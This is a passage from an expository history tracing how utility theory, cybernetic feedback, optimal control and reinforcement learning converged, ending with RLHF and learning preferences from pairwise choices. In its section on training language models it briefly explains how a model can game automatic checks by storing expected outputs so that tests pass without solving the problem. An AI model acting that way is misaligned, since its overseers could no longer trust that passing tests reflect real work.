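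Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) supplied a theory of such beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities in their lotteries as given, but nobody can tell the woman in Thoma's example how likely her boat is to be seaworthy. Savage described a decision as a choice between acts whose outcomes depend on which state of the world is true. Thoma notes that this has been the standard way to set out decision problems ever since.

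| | Boat is seaworthy | Boat is not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | No storm damage (utility 1) | Storm damage (utility 0) |
| Stay in home town | Life as usual (0.7) | Life as usual (0.7) |

Savage inferred the probabilities from choices between bets. In this example, she is offered a choice of two bets, one paying £100 if the boat proves seaworthy and the other paying £100 if a ball drawn from a hundred is red. If she prefers to bet on the boat when 79 balls are red, and on the balls when 81 are red, her probability that the boat is sound is about 0.8. The prize is the same in both bets, so its utility cancels out. Living on the boat then has an expected utility of 0.8, against 0.7 for staying, so she should move. If her probability were below 0.7, she should stay.

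This inference depends on £100 being worth the same to her whether or not the boat leaks. If she would need the money more after a storm, her bets reflect what she wants as well as what she believes. Savage had to assume that such cases don't arise. The number also may not represent her beliefs, since according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, a person's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms and still be quite disconnected from her actual beliefs. Savage was more interested in how the number is used. In a passage that the philosopher Michael Titelbaum quotes, he wrote that his notion of probability "should be judged by the contribution it makes to the theory of decision".

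Savage built on Ramsey's outline and on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. The reference article *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* counts these writers' theorems, and a later one by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, as the most influential of their kind, and none of these theorems contains a feedback loop.

### What Wiener thought of game theory

In his 1960 article on automation, Wiener argued that the theory of games did not describe machines such as Samuel's checkers program. He accepted it for noughts and crosses, where a player can consider every possibility and prepare for the best reply. Nobody can do this in chess or checkers, and he saw no reason to believe that preparing for the best reply would be the best policy against an opponent with the same limits. He added that war and business competition have no complete theory either.

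Wiener's main example was Nelson. If Nelson had assumed that the enemy would use the best possible strategy, he would have committed himself to a long, indecisive and perhaps losing war. He attacked boldly because he knew from earlier battles how inexperienced the continental navies were. In the same way, a chess player may plan for the habits he has found in his opponent's past games rather than for a perfect opponent.

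Wiener concluded that a realistic theory of games has to work at several levels. Within a game, the player follows a fixed policy. Between games, he studies the record to see which policies have done well, as a learning machine does when it resets its weights. He also has to decide how much weight to give old games, since developments in chess make them less relevant. A shrewd player may also see that a fashionable policy is about to be abandoned. Wiener thought it futile to look for the policy that is best at all these levels together, and compared the attempt to the paradoxes Bertrand Russell had found in logic.

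Rock, paper, scissors shows what is right in this. A player who picks each with a probability of one third breaks even on average against anybody, and game theory recommends this safe policy. But suppose the record shows that her opponent plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If she always plays paper, she wins half the games and loses a quarter, so at £1 a game she gains 25p on average, while the safe policy would gain her nothing. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, however, she loses every game. The safe policy protects her against this, but Wiener's does so only if she sees the change coming. His anti-aircraft predictor had failed in a similar way when he set its weights from one flight and tested them on another.

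Wiener's criticism applies to the perfect opponent in game theory, but not to Savage's decision theory. Someone who plays paper because of the record is maximising her expected utility, using probabilities drawn from experience. Wiener does not mention Savage in the article, although the two had belonged to the same small group.

Wiener also exaggerated when he wrote that von Neumann's theory has no very close relation to how game-playing machines work. Samuel's program looked ahead in the way von Neumann's theory describes, but stopped before the end of the game. Kun (2026), reviewing a book on rational decisions by the Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht, reports Recht's account that computer chess failed when it imitated human experts and succeeded through searching moves, self-play, learned estimates of value and a great deal of computing power.

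### People who belonged to both groups

Von Neumann is the most obvious link between the two subjects, but the dates make it unlikely that his theory of choice came from cybernetics. He proved his main theorem about two-player games in 1928, and he was already an established expert on games when he met Wiener's circle. His book with Morgenstern came out two years before the first Macy conference. Some lists of participants in the conferences include Morgenstern, but the American Society for Cybernetics states that no economist attended. Even if Morgenstern did attend, his contribution to utility theory was already in print.

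Savage joined the group later, so it could more easily have influenced him. But during the war he had worked at Columbia University with Wald and the economist Milton Friedman, among statisticians who advised the military. In 1948 he and Friedman published a paper on why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which was an economist's question about utility. When he spoke about decisions at the 1951 Macy conference, he was bringing the cyberneticians a theory from outside their field.

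McCulloch, who objected to that talk, had already published an argument against one of the axioms. In a 1945 paper he described a network of nerve cells that would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. An animal with these preferences has no scale of value, because A would have to rank both above and below C. The usual reply is that somebody with such preferences is easy to exploit. If she holds C, she will pay a penny to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C, so she ends up with C again and is three pence poorer. That gives her a reason to make her preferences consistent, which is relevant to Savage's question of what a consistent chooser should do. It doesn't show that brains have to produce consistent preferences, and McCulloch was asking what a nervous system can do.

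The two groups also shared a patron, the mathematician Warren Weaver. He oversaw the contract for Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor and later ran the Applied Mathematics Panel, which organised mathematical work for the American military from 1942 to 1946. Wald's and Savage's group at Columbia worked for this panel. According to Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, the panel employed economists and statisticians as well as pure mathematicians, and Weaver encouraged a shared mathematical language for control mechanisms. In December 1945 Merrill Flood wrote to Weaver that analysts should apply their methods to "between war" problems of statesmanship and military planning. If the same officials were paying both groups to find calculable answers under uncertainty, the groups' theories would probably look alike even if neither had borrowed from the other.

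### Herbert Simon's factories

Simon openly borrowed from servomechanism theory. *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (Simon, 1952), published in the economics journal *Econometrica*, treated a factory manager as part of a feedback device. The Air Force was paying his business school, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, to study how firms could respond to changes in demand, such as those a war would bring.

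Suppose a factory sells 20 trucks a week and wants 100 in stock. It makes 20 a week plus half of any shortfall. If the stock is 60, the factory makes 40, and the stock rises to 80. The next week it makes 30, and the stock rises to 90. Now let sales increase to 30 a week while the rule stays the same. The factory makes 30 a week only when the shortfall is 20, so the stock settles at 80 and never returns to 100. Engineers had methods for finding such lasting errors and for checking whether a rule would make the stock swing up and down. Simon brought these methods to the control of production.

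He also added a cost criterion for comparing decision rules. A manager could use feedback theory to check whether a rule was stable, but not to decide whether a full warehouse next week was worth paying overtime this week. That depends on what overtime and empty shelves cost, which is a question for economics.

Simon chose the form of the cost partly for convenience. Klein describes how he worked backwards, by asking what kind of cost would make the engineers' calculating methods strictly correct. The answer was a quadratic cost, which rises with the square of the deviation from the best level, like Wiener's mean squared error. If a factory makes *p* units and demand is *D*, the average of the squared gap is

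average of (*p* − *D*)² = (*p* − average *D*)² + variance of *D*

The manager can change only the first term, so the best plan is to make the average. If demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, making 100 gives an average cost of 400, and making 110 gives 500. Simon proved a more general version for plans that cover many periods and called it certainty equivalence. When costs are quadratic, a manager can plan as if demand were certain to equal its expected value. This saves a lot of work but depends heavily on the shape of the cost. With the same demand, if every unit of unmet demand costs £3 and every unsold unit costs £1, making 100 costs £40 on average and making 120 costs only £20.

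From 1952 Simon, the engineer and economist Charles Holt and their colleagues worked for the Navy on a paint factory that regularly made about 1,500 items. They wanted a rule that a manager could set up with a desk calculator and recalculate in five minutes a month. They used quadratic costs and dynamic programming, a method for planning in stages. Klein reports that they concluded the rule would have cut costs by 8.5 per cent a year. This figure came from comparing the plant's actual performance over six years with what they calculated the rule would have achieved, not from a trial in the factory. Estimating costs at twice or half their true level would have raised actual costs by only 11 per cent.

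The team also needed forecasts of sales, and the formula they settled on came from wartime control engineering:

new forecast = old forecast + *w* × (actual sales − old forecast)

If *w* is 0.2 and sales of 130 follow a forecast of 100, the next forecast is 106. Klein traces the formula to the gunsights of American bombers, which smoothed the movements of a gunner following a fighter. Robert Brown, an engineer who had used it in anti-submarine work, recommended it to businesses in 1956. Holt visited him and extended it to trends and seasons. The formula separately reached economists through the engineer Bill Phillips, who passed it to Friedman. Friedman passed it to Philip Cagan, and both used it in theories of how people form expectations about income and prices.

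In 1955 Simon and his colleague William Cooper contrasted "rational" with "adaptive" behaviour. The rational man of economics assigns probabilities to possible futures and finds the best response, while an adaptive system makes sure it can adjust to whatever happens. This is a cybernetic criticism of economics and resembles what Wiener wrote about games five years later.

Simon's best-known alternative to maximising was satisficing, which means searching for an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide to take the first offer of at least £200,000. If the offers are £180,000 and then £205,000, she accepts the second without working out the chance that a third would have been higher. If nothing acceptable arrives for months, she lowers her target. To find the best policy, she would need to know the probabilities of all future offers and the cost of waiting.

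Her target works much like a set point, and her search is much like that of Ashby's homeostat, which stopped at the first setting that kept it within its limits. But Simon does not seem to have got the idea from feedback theory. He had written about the limits of human rationality in *Administrative Behavior* in 1947. In Klein's account, this became a theory of choice with limited computing power because Simon discovered, while making rules for factories, that nobody had the data or the machines to find the true optimum.

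### Recht's account of the 1940s

Recht (2026), in *The Irrational Decision*, connects these separate lines. He argues that mathematicians of the 1940s set out to design computers that could act as ideal rational agents, and settled on a peculiar definition of rationality in which every decision is a statistical question of risk. NYU's abstract for a talk he gave in May, also titled *The Irrational Decision* (2026), lists information theory, linear programming, game theory and neural networks as the tools of that decade, and presents them as the foundation of a new standard for judging human decisions.

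Linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of activities when resources are limited, shows the strengths and limits Recht has in mind. An early problem was to find the cheapest adequate diet. According to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a favourable review of his book, the answer cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. The calculation was correct, but its objective left out whether anyone would want to eat the food. Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher, makes the same point about his own field in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*, writing that researchers often fool themselves by inventing an incorrect proxy and declaring it the perfect objective.

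The mathematician and programmer Jeremy Kun agrees with Recht that people overuse this kind of rationality, but is not persuaded that computers are responsible. As Kun reads the book, the people who hoped in the 1960s and 1970s to compute their way to a better society were mostly different people from the behavioural economists and medical boards it criticises, and Recht gives no evidence of a direct connection. Almost all the failures Recht describes could have happened with pencil and paper. Even one of the successes he describes, the system that matches American medical graduates with hospitals, ran for nearly fifty years before computers were involved.

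Kun's objection to the causal claim is strong. Ramsey had defined rational choice in terms of probability and utility twenty years before there were electronic computers to design, so the mathematicians of the 1940s cannot have invented the definition in order to build them. Recht's account explains the spread of that definition better than its origin. War work rewarded methods that gave a number, and computers later made the numbers easy to compute. Recht's account also gives cybernetics only a modest part, since neural networks are the only one of his four tools that clearly came from Wiener's circle.

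### Is "led to" too strong?

The theory of utility did not come from cybernetics. Ramsey wrote before cybernetics existed, von Neumann and Morgenstern published before it had a name, and the debts Savage acknowledged were to them and to other students of probability. If Wiener had never worked on feedback, their theorems would almost certainly be the same. To show otherwise, a historian would need something like a draft or a letter in which one of them used feedback theory for a step in the argument.

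Wiener's predictor and Wald's statistics probably developed in parallel. Both men chose procedures by their average loss, at about the same time and under pressure from the same war. Wald had started by 1939, before Wiener began work on the predictor.

The influence on Simon's production rules and the forecasting formula is documented, so "led to" is fair for both. The economists took the engineering theory of servomechanisms, however, and added their own measure of cost. Klein shows that Simon and Holt relied on wartime studies of gunsights and predictors. Engineers would have written most of these studies without Wiener's larger claim that animals, machines and minds work in the same way.

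## How did feedback control and utility come together in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning gives a feedback controller a number to maximise over time, and the controller learns how by trial and error. The mathematics came from optimal control, which mathematicians and engineers developed in the 1950s, and the idea of trial and error came from psychologists' studies of animal learning. Researchers worked on the two separately for decades and joined them fully only in 1989.

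### From a set point to a total cost

A designer needs more than stability to choose a gain. In the thermostat example without delay, any gain between 0 and 2 eventually brings the room to its set point, so the designer has to decide how bad one degree of error is compared with the effort of removing it. Simon had added costs of this kind to his factory rules. In optimal control, the designer specifies the cost of every step and looks for the rule with the lowest total cost.

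Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, worked out a general method. In *Dynamic Programming and Stochastic Control Processes*, Bellman (1958) considered how a controller could keep a system on a known course while random forces disturbed it. He chose the feedback that would minimise the expected total cost of straying from the course. A thermostat's set point is the simplest such course because it stays constant. Bellman also considered minimising the chance that the largest deviation would exceed a fixed bound. That is closer to what Wiener had wanted from his anti-aircraft predictor, because a shell works only if it bursts near enough to its target. Computers then had so little memory that the method worked mainly for very simple systems, such as those fully described by a position and a speed.

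Bellman and Kalaba's *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control* (1959) treated feedback control as a series of decisions, each affecting the later ones. This made control a problem of choice, so utility theory could also apply to it.

### Bellman's equation

Bellman's method avoids comparing whole plans, which is impractical because ten possible actions at each of ten steps make ten billion plans. It gives every state a value, the total reward the controller can expect if it acts as well as possible from there on. A controller that knows the values of all the states it might reach next only has to look one step ahead.

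This method is usually applied to a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A single temperature reading may therefore not be enough to define a state. If a thermostat acts on the reading from one step earlier, predicting the next temperature requires the last two readings, so the state has to include both.

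In symbols, with *s* for the present state, *a* for an action and *s*′ for a possible next state, Bellman's equation is

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)]

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, when the controller takes the action that makes this sum largest. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. If the designer states costs instead of rewards, the controller takes the action with the smallest sum.

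The weighted sum in the middle has the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility, with the value of each next state as its utility. But the equation also assumes, as their axioms do not, that the utility of a whole sequence of events is the sum of the discounted rewards at each step. Someone who judges a journey by its worst moment does not fit this assumption, although a designer can sometimes work around this by including the worst moment so far in the state.

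### A feedback rule from a stated cost

A small example shows how a feedback rule follows from an objective. Let *x* be the error and *u* the correction, so that

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

The penalty at each step is *x*² + *ru*², where *r* is the weight on effort relative to error. The example has no random disturbances or discounting.

If the starting error doubles, the controller can double every correction, which doubles every later error and multiplies every cost by four. The lowest total cost is therefore proportional to *x*², and we can write it as *px*² for some number *p*. Bellman's equation becomes

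*px*² = min over *u* of [*x*² + *ru*² + *p*(*x* + *u*)²]

The bracket is smallest where its derivative with respect to *u* is zero:

2*ru* + 2*p*(*x* + *u*) = 0, so *u* = −[*p*/(*p* + *r*)]*x*

This is negative feedback with a gain of *p*/(*p* + *r*). Putting it back into the equation and dividing by *x*² gives

*p* = 1 + *pr*/(*p* + *r*), or *p*² = *p* + *r*

When *r* is 1, the positive solution is *p* = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The gain is then 1.618/2.618, or about 0.618, so the best rule is *u* = −0.618*x*. With a starting error of 4, other gains cost more:

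| Gain | Error after one step | Error after two steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 34.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 26.7 |
| 0.618 | 1.53 | 0.58 | 25.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| 1.5 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 69.3 |

A gain of 1 removes the error at once but uses too much effort. Both the gain and the rule that the correction should be proportional to the error came from minimizing the cost function, so the designer did not have to specify either.

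Nothing disturbs the system in this example, so the designer could calculate the corrections in advance (−2.47, −0.94 and so on) and get the same total without measuring anything. Feedback becomes necessary when unpredictable disturbances change the error. If the disturbances are independent and average zero, the rule with the lowest average cost still has a gain of 0.618, but the precalculated corrections soon fail.

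Rudolf Kalman, an engineer and mathematician, extended the method to systems with many variables. According to Bernhard and Deschamps's *Kalman on dynamics and control* (2017), economists remember him mainly for his filter, which keeps updating an estimate of something nobody can observe directly, but he also played a key part in recursive macroeconomics. Economists learned from control engineers here, as with Simon's factories.

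### Inferring the cost from the behaviour

In 1964 Kalman turned the problem round. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which costs would make a given control rule the best one. In the example, the gain *k* is *p*/(*p* + *r*). Since *p* + *r* equals *p*², the gain is simply 1/*p*, so

*r* = *p*² − *p* = (1 − *k*)/*k*²

If the observed gain is 0.5, then *r* is 0.5/0.25, or 2. The controller behaves as if a unit of squared effort were twice as bad as a unit of squared error.

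This resembles Ramsey's method of working out a person's utilities from her bets, and it has a similar limit. Behaviour determines the cost only up to scale, because a cost of 10*x*² + 20*u*² leads to the same rule as *x*² + 2*u*².

The inference also depends on the controller being optimal, and a small departure from optimality can change the inferred weight on effort a lot. Suppose the true weight is 1 but the controller uses a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.618. In the table, its total cost rises only 3 per cent, from 25.9 to 26.7. An observer who assumes the controller is optimal would conclude that the weight is 2, twice its true value.

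The observer must also assume a form for the controller's cost. A gain of 1.5 gives an *r* of about −0.22, which would reward effort, so no cost of this form with a positive weight on effort can explain a controller that overshoots. But Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback rule without memory is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include a term that multiplies the state by the control. A simple case is (*u* + 1.5*x*)², which is zero whenever the controller follows *u* = −1.5*x*. A similar cost makes a gain of 2.5 optimal, even though that gain makes the error grow without limit. Such a cost restates the rule without explaining it. An observer therefore learns something by assuming optimality only if the possible costs are limited beforehand.

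### Trial and error

Solving Bellman's equation requires knowing the probabilities and rewards, but an animal in a new place doesn't know them. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described how it might manage without them, in what he called the law of effect. An animal becomes more likely to repeat its response to a situation if satisfaction follows, and less likely if discomfort follows. In 1948 Turing sketched a computing machine that would make random choices where it had no instructions, then keep them if a "pleasure" signal arrived and cancel them if a "pain" signal did.

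Donald Michie, a British researcher, built a working example from matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stood for a position in noughts and crosses and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used if the result was good and removed beads if it was bad. Engineers began to use the term "reinforcement learning" in the same decade. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) includes Raytheon's Cybertron among the early machines. Cybertron used a punched-tape memory and analysed sonar signals, heart traces and speech.

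Most researchers then moved to supervised learning, in which somebody gives the system the correct answer to each example. The change was easy to miss because Rosenblatt and others kept using the language of reward and punishment for machines that learned from correct answers. Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of adding up future utility to a 1960 paper by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff. That seems wrong, because their rule also relied on correct answers, and Bellman had already published his value function.

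### Klopf's neurons

A. Harry Klopf, who worked at an Air Force laboratory, brought trial and error back by attacking a main idea of cybernetics. Ashby had concluded that homeostasis was the goal of much, if not all, normal adult behaviour. Klopf (1972) argued in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* that it was only a subgoal. An animal must keep its body in balance to stay alive, but on his theory its main goal is to maximise the stimulation of its nerve cells and minimise their inhibition. He called the condition in which such a quantity is at its maximum "heterostasis", and thought animals seldom or never reach it.

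Klopf reasoned by analogy. He compared nerve cells in a brain to people in a society, borrowed Aristotle's idea that people seek happiness, and concluded that neurons seek it too, with excitation as their pleasure and inhibition as their pain. He admitted that the reasoning was not rigorous but said he had pursued it because experiments seemed to support it.

He proposed that a neuron's connections change according to the effects that return to it in the few seconds after it fires. Excitation would strengthen the excitatory connections that helped to make it fire, and inhibition would strengthen the inhibitory connections that were active when it fired. The neuron would therefore become more likely to fire in circumstances where firing had brought it excitation. This is the law of effect applied to a single cell, and it is also a feedback loop.

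Klopf noticed that a neuron could increase its excitation trivially, by turning all its excitatory connections up to their limits and its inhibitory ones down to zero. Its excitation would then be high whatever happened around it. He ruled this out by choosing a learning rule that depends on what follows each firing, because only such a rule could support learning and survival. The objective alone was not enough to produce useful behaviour, so he also had to restrict how the neuron could pursue it.

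He then claimed that families, cities and nations are maximisers because their members are. That does not follow, since two countries in an arms race may each be trying to become safer and together make both less safe.

Klopf still drew on cybernetics. He defined seeking a goal as using feedback to move towards a state, and he gave a section of his report to cybernetic research. He suggested that cybernetic learning machines had disappointed people because they lacked a good enough mechanism for maximising.

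### Barto and Sutton

From 1977 the Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts to assess Klopf's theory. The project employed Andrew Barto, who had a doctorate in computer science. Richard Sutton, a graduate student with a degree in psychology, soon joined him. Barto recalls in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, that William Kilmer, one of the three professors in charge, had worked with McCulloch. Reinforcement learning therefore has a direct personal link to Wiener's circle, but the idea Barto and Sutton took from the project was Klopf's objection to homeostasis.

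They kept only part of the theory, the proposal that a system should learn to maximise the sum of its rewards over time instead of reducing its errors to zero. An error shows a learner whether its response was too high or too low, so whoever supplies the error must know the right response. A reward is only a score, as in Barto's example of a film-maker who sees the percentage of favourable reviews a film received. The percentage does not show what would have made the film better, so the film-maker has to try different kinds of film and see how they score.

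### Temporal-difference learning

Barto and Sutton still had to explain how a learner could judge an action whose reward comes much later. Bellman's equation relates each state to the states that may follow it, but the usual solution method works backwards from the end, using a complete model of the system. A learner has to move forwards and may have no model. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), Bellman and Kalaba had already proposed dynamic programming as a basis for controllers that improve with experience, including "learning servomechanisms". Researchers took about thirty years to fully connect dynamic programming with learning.

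Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, uses the estimated value of the next state to correct the estimate for the present one:

*V*(now) becomes *V*(now) + *α* × [reward + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)]

Imagine a robot that starts in room A and goes through room B to a charger. Charging brings a reward of 10 and ends the trip, and nothing else brings a reward. Let *γ* be 0.9 and *α* be 0.1, and let the robot start with a value of 0 for both rooms. On the first trip, going from A to B teaches it nothing, because B's value is still 0. When it reaches the charger from B, B's value rises to

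0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1

On the second trip, the robot leaves A and arrives in a room that now has a value of 1, so A's value rises to

0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.09

B's value then rises to 1.9. After many trips, B's value approaches 10 and A's approaches 9, although the robot never receives a reward for leaving A.

The update is negative feedback applied to a prediction, with the quantity in square brackets as the error and *α* as the gain. Barto and Sutton had given up correcting actions by their errors, because nobody knows the right action. But the robot can still correct its predictions by comparing them with what it finds a moment later. Samuel's checkers program had used the same idea, though Barto and Sutton developed their version from theories of animal learning and only later recognised the connection.

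Christopher Watkins joined this method to optimal control. In *Turing Award 2025*, he describes himself as "a thoroughly unsuccessful graduate student" at Cambridge from 1982 to 1985, when he tried to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how children's intelligence develops. He then worked on expert systems at Philips. His 1989 thesis introduced Q-learning, which estimates a value *Q* for each action in each state:

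*Q*(*s*, *a*) becomes *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [reward + *γ* × (largest *Q* in *s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Once the robot has good estimates, it can pick the action with the highest *Q*, and it needs no map or table of probabilities.

But the robot may settle on a worse action before its estimates are good. Suppose room A also has a weak socket, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the trip. If the robot tries the socket first, its estimate for the socket rises to 0.5 while its estimate for walking to B is still 0. A robot that always picks the action with the higher estimate will use the socket forever and never learn that walking to B is worth 9. To learn this, it has to explore by sometimes choosing an action that has a lower estimate.

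Watkins proved that the estimates converge on the correct values with probability one if the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the gain falls at a suitable rate. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) called the need to keep trying every action a weak condition, because any method that could solve the problem would have to meet it. But the proof also assumes a separate entry for every combination of state and action, which is impossible in a large problem. A neural network can estimate the missing entries from similar ones. Sutton and colleagues reported good results with this approach in simulations, but they did not know how far the guarantee extended to such networks.

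They presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a direct method. An indirect method first estimates a model of the system and then calculates the best rule from it. The robot could, for instance, map the rooms and then solve Bellman's equation for the map. Q-learning skips the map and needs far less calculation at each step. Sutton's Dyna system combined the two approaches. It learned a model while it acted, used the model to generate imaginary experience, and learned from that as well.

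### Regulation and maximisation

Sutton and colleagues divided control problems into those of following a reference, such as a set point, and those of maximizing or minimizing some quantity. Engineers usually preferred a reference because the mathematics was easier and the controllers were more reliable, but someone has to supply that reference. The designer of a walking robot may not know what path each limb should follow but can easily state the objective of moving forward without falling over or damaging the robot.

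The two kinds of system seem to differ in when they stop. A thermostat stops acting once the error is zero. A factory controller that gets a reward for every bottle has no stopping point, because one more bottle always increases its total.

However, the contrast depends on whether the objective has a best value that the system can reach. A designer can turn a set point of 20 degrees into a reward of −(temperature − 20)², which reaches its maximum of 0 at exactly 20 degrees. Bellman's controller of 1958 was of this kind, and so is the one with the gain of 0.618. A set point can also produce endless effort. If somebody sets a thermostat to 100 degrees in an ordinary house, the heating never stops. Lambert and colleagues make the related point that most costs in control engineering allow an explicit best solution, such as the least energy a machine can use, whereas a model of human preferences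 does not.

A controller that looks ahead also differs from a thermostat, even when its objective has a reachable best value. Suppose the room is at its set point of 20 degrees, but there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will open a window and cool it by 4 degrees. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 16, or 1.6. A controller that maximises expected future reward would lock the window now if the penalty for doing so were less than 1.6, whereas a thermostat would wait until the room got cold. So writing a set point as a reward does not by itself make a planner stop acting when it reaches the set point, as a thermostat does, and anyone who proposes such objectives for AI has to allow for this.

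### Training language models

In 2025 and 2026, developers of leading language models first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve their answers. In the simplest description, the state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and the model is the policy. A reward usually comes only when the answer is complete.

Reward can come from a reward model, which learns from people's judgments to score answers. Training a language model against these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nosrati and colleagues describe RLHF as a control loop in which the language model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. They are right about the loop, but their claim that RLHF applies the classical principle of error correction is misleading. A score does not include the correct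 answer, so the language model has no error like a thermostat's, which is the difference between the target temperature and the measured one.

Automatic checks are another source of reward. A program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, run the model's code against a set of tests, or check a formal proof line by line. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described using such checks to train its R1 model. The checks are easy to run and do not depend on anyone's taste, but they reward only what they measure, so code that stores the expected outputs can pass its tests without solving the problem.

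Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a problem and four pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.25. The training method subtracts this average, so each successful attempt scores 0.75 and each failed one scores −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. DeepSeek's method also divides the scores by their spread. In 1992 Ronald Williams, Sutton and Barto's co-author, published a general rule for adjusting a policy directly in this way. The method does not have to estimate the value of each state, so it draws less on Bellman's equation than Q-learning does and is closer to Thorndike's law of effect.

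The model can also reach the maximum of a pass-or-fail reward. If all sixteen attempts at a problem pass, the average reward is 1 and every score is 0, so the model learns nothing more from that problem. Training can then make progress only on problems the model still sometimes fails.

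## How did machines come to learn human preferences?

A reward model scores each answer, but the people whose judgments train it usually just choose which of two answers they prefer. Psychologists, statisticians and economists worked out how to turn such choices into scores decades before anyone trained a language model.

### Turning choices into scores

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure opinions that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. Few people can put a number on that, but most can say which of two crimes is worse. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of each crime's seriousness varies randomly along a bell curve. When two crimes are close in seriousness, the impressions often swap order, so people disagree about which is worse. Nearly everyone agrees when the crimes are far apart, so the share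 of people who choose each crime can be used to measure the distance between them.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that is easier to use, and which Ernst Zermelo had applied to chess players in 1929. If A has the score *a* and B has the score *b*, then

P(A over B) = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a*−*b*))

The odds in favour of A are *e*^(*a*−*b*) to 1. If 75 per cent of judges prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1, so the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. The odds depend only on this difference, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change them. Chess ratings work the same way but use a different unit, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a difference of about 191 points.

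The formula also predicts how judges will compare A with C. If 75 per cent of judges also prefer B to C, then A and C differ by 2.20, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so 90 per cent should prefer A to C. Thurstone's bell curve predicts 91 per cent, so the choice between the two models hardly matters here. If only 60 per cent of the judges prefer A to C, no single scale of this kind fits their preferences.

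In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the formula from pairs to any number of options. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus, Luce's rule predicts that a third will choose each, although the drivers have no reason to stop driving.

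In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula by assuming that each person picks the option with the highest utility. Researchers cannot observe everything that affects utility, so he treated the unobserved part as random. He used the method to forecast that 6.3 per cent of commuters would take the new BART railway around San Francisco, and the actual share was 6.2 per cent.

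A 75 per cent split can have two different causes. One judge may waver, choosing A three times in four, or three judges may firmly prefer A while a fourth firmly prefers B. The formula gives the same scores in both cases.

The scores also differ from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which depend on the risks a person would accept. Bradley and Terry's scores depend on how often people choose one option over another, not on how much they care. If every judge slightly prefers A to B, the best-fitting difference between the scores is infinite.

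### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Another way to find out what people want is to watch what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Kalman had asked which cost functions would make a given linear controller optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell asked the corresponding question about Markov decision processes and found that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal.

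Many different rewards can explain why a robot walks from room A through room B to its charger. A reward of 10 for charging explains the walk, and so does any positive multiple of it, as with Kalman's costs. A reward of zero for everything also explains it, because every policy is then equally good. If the charger stands against the north wall, a reward for reaching that wall explains the walk just as well as a reward for charging. But if somebody moves the charger to the south wall, those two rewards lead the robot to opposite ends of the room.

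Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by rules of thumb, such as preferring the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it provides no evidence about whether the robot is rewarded for reaching the charger or the wall. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirmed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. They also showed how to resolve the ambiguity when the chooser's actions include a known kind of randomness, by observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, for example after moving the charger.

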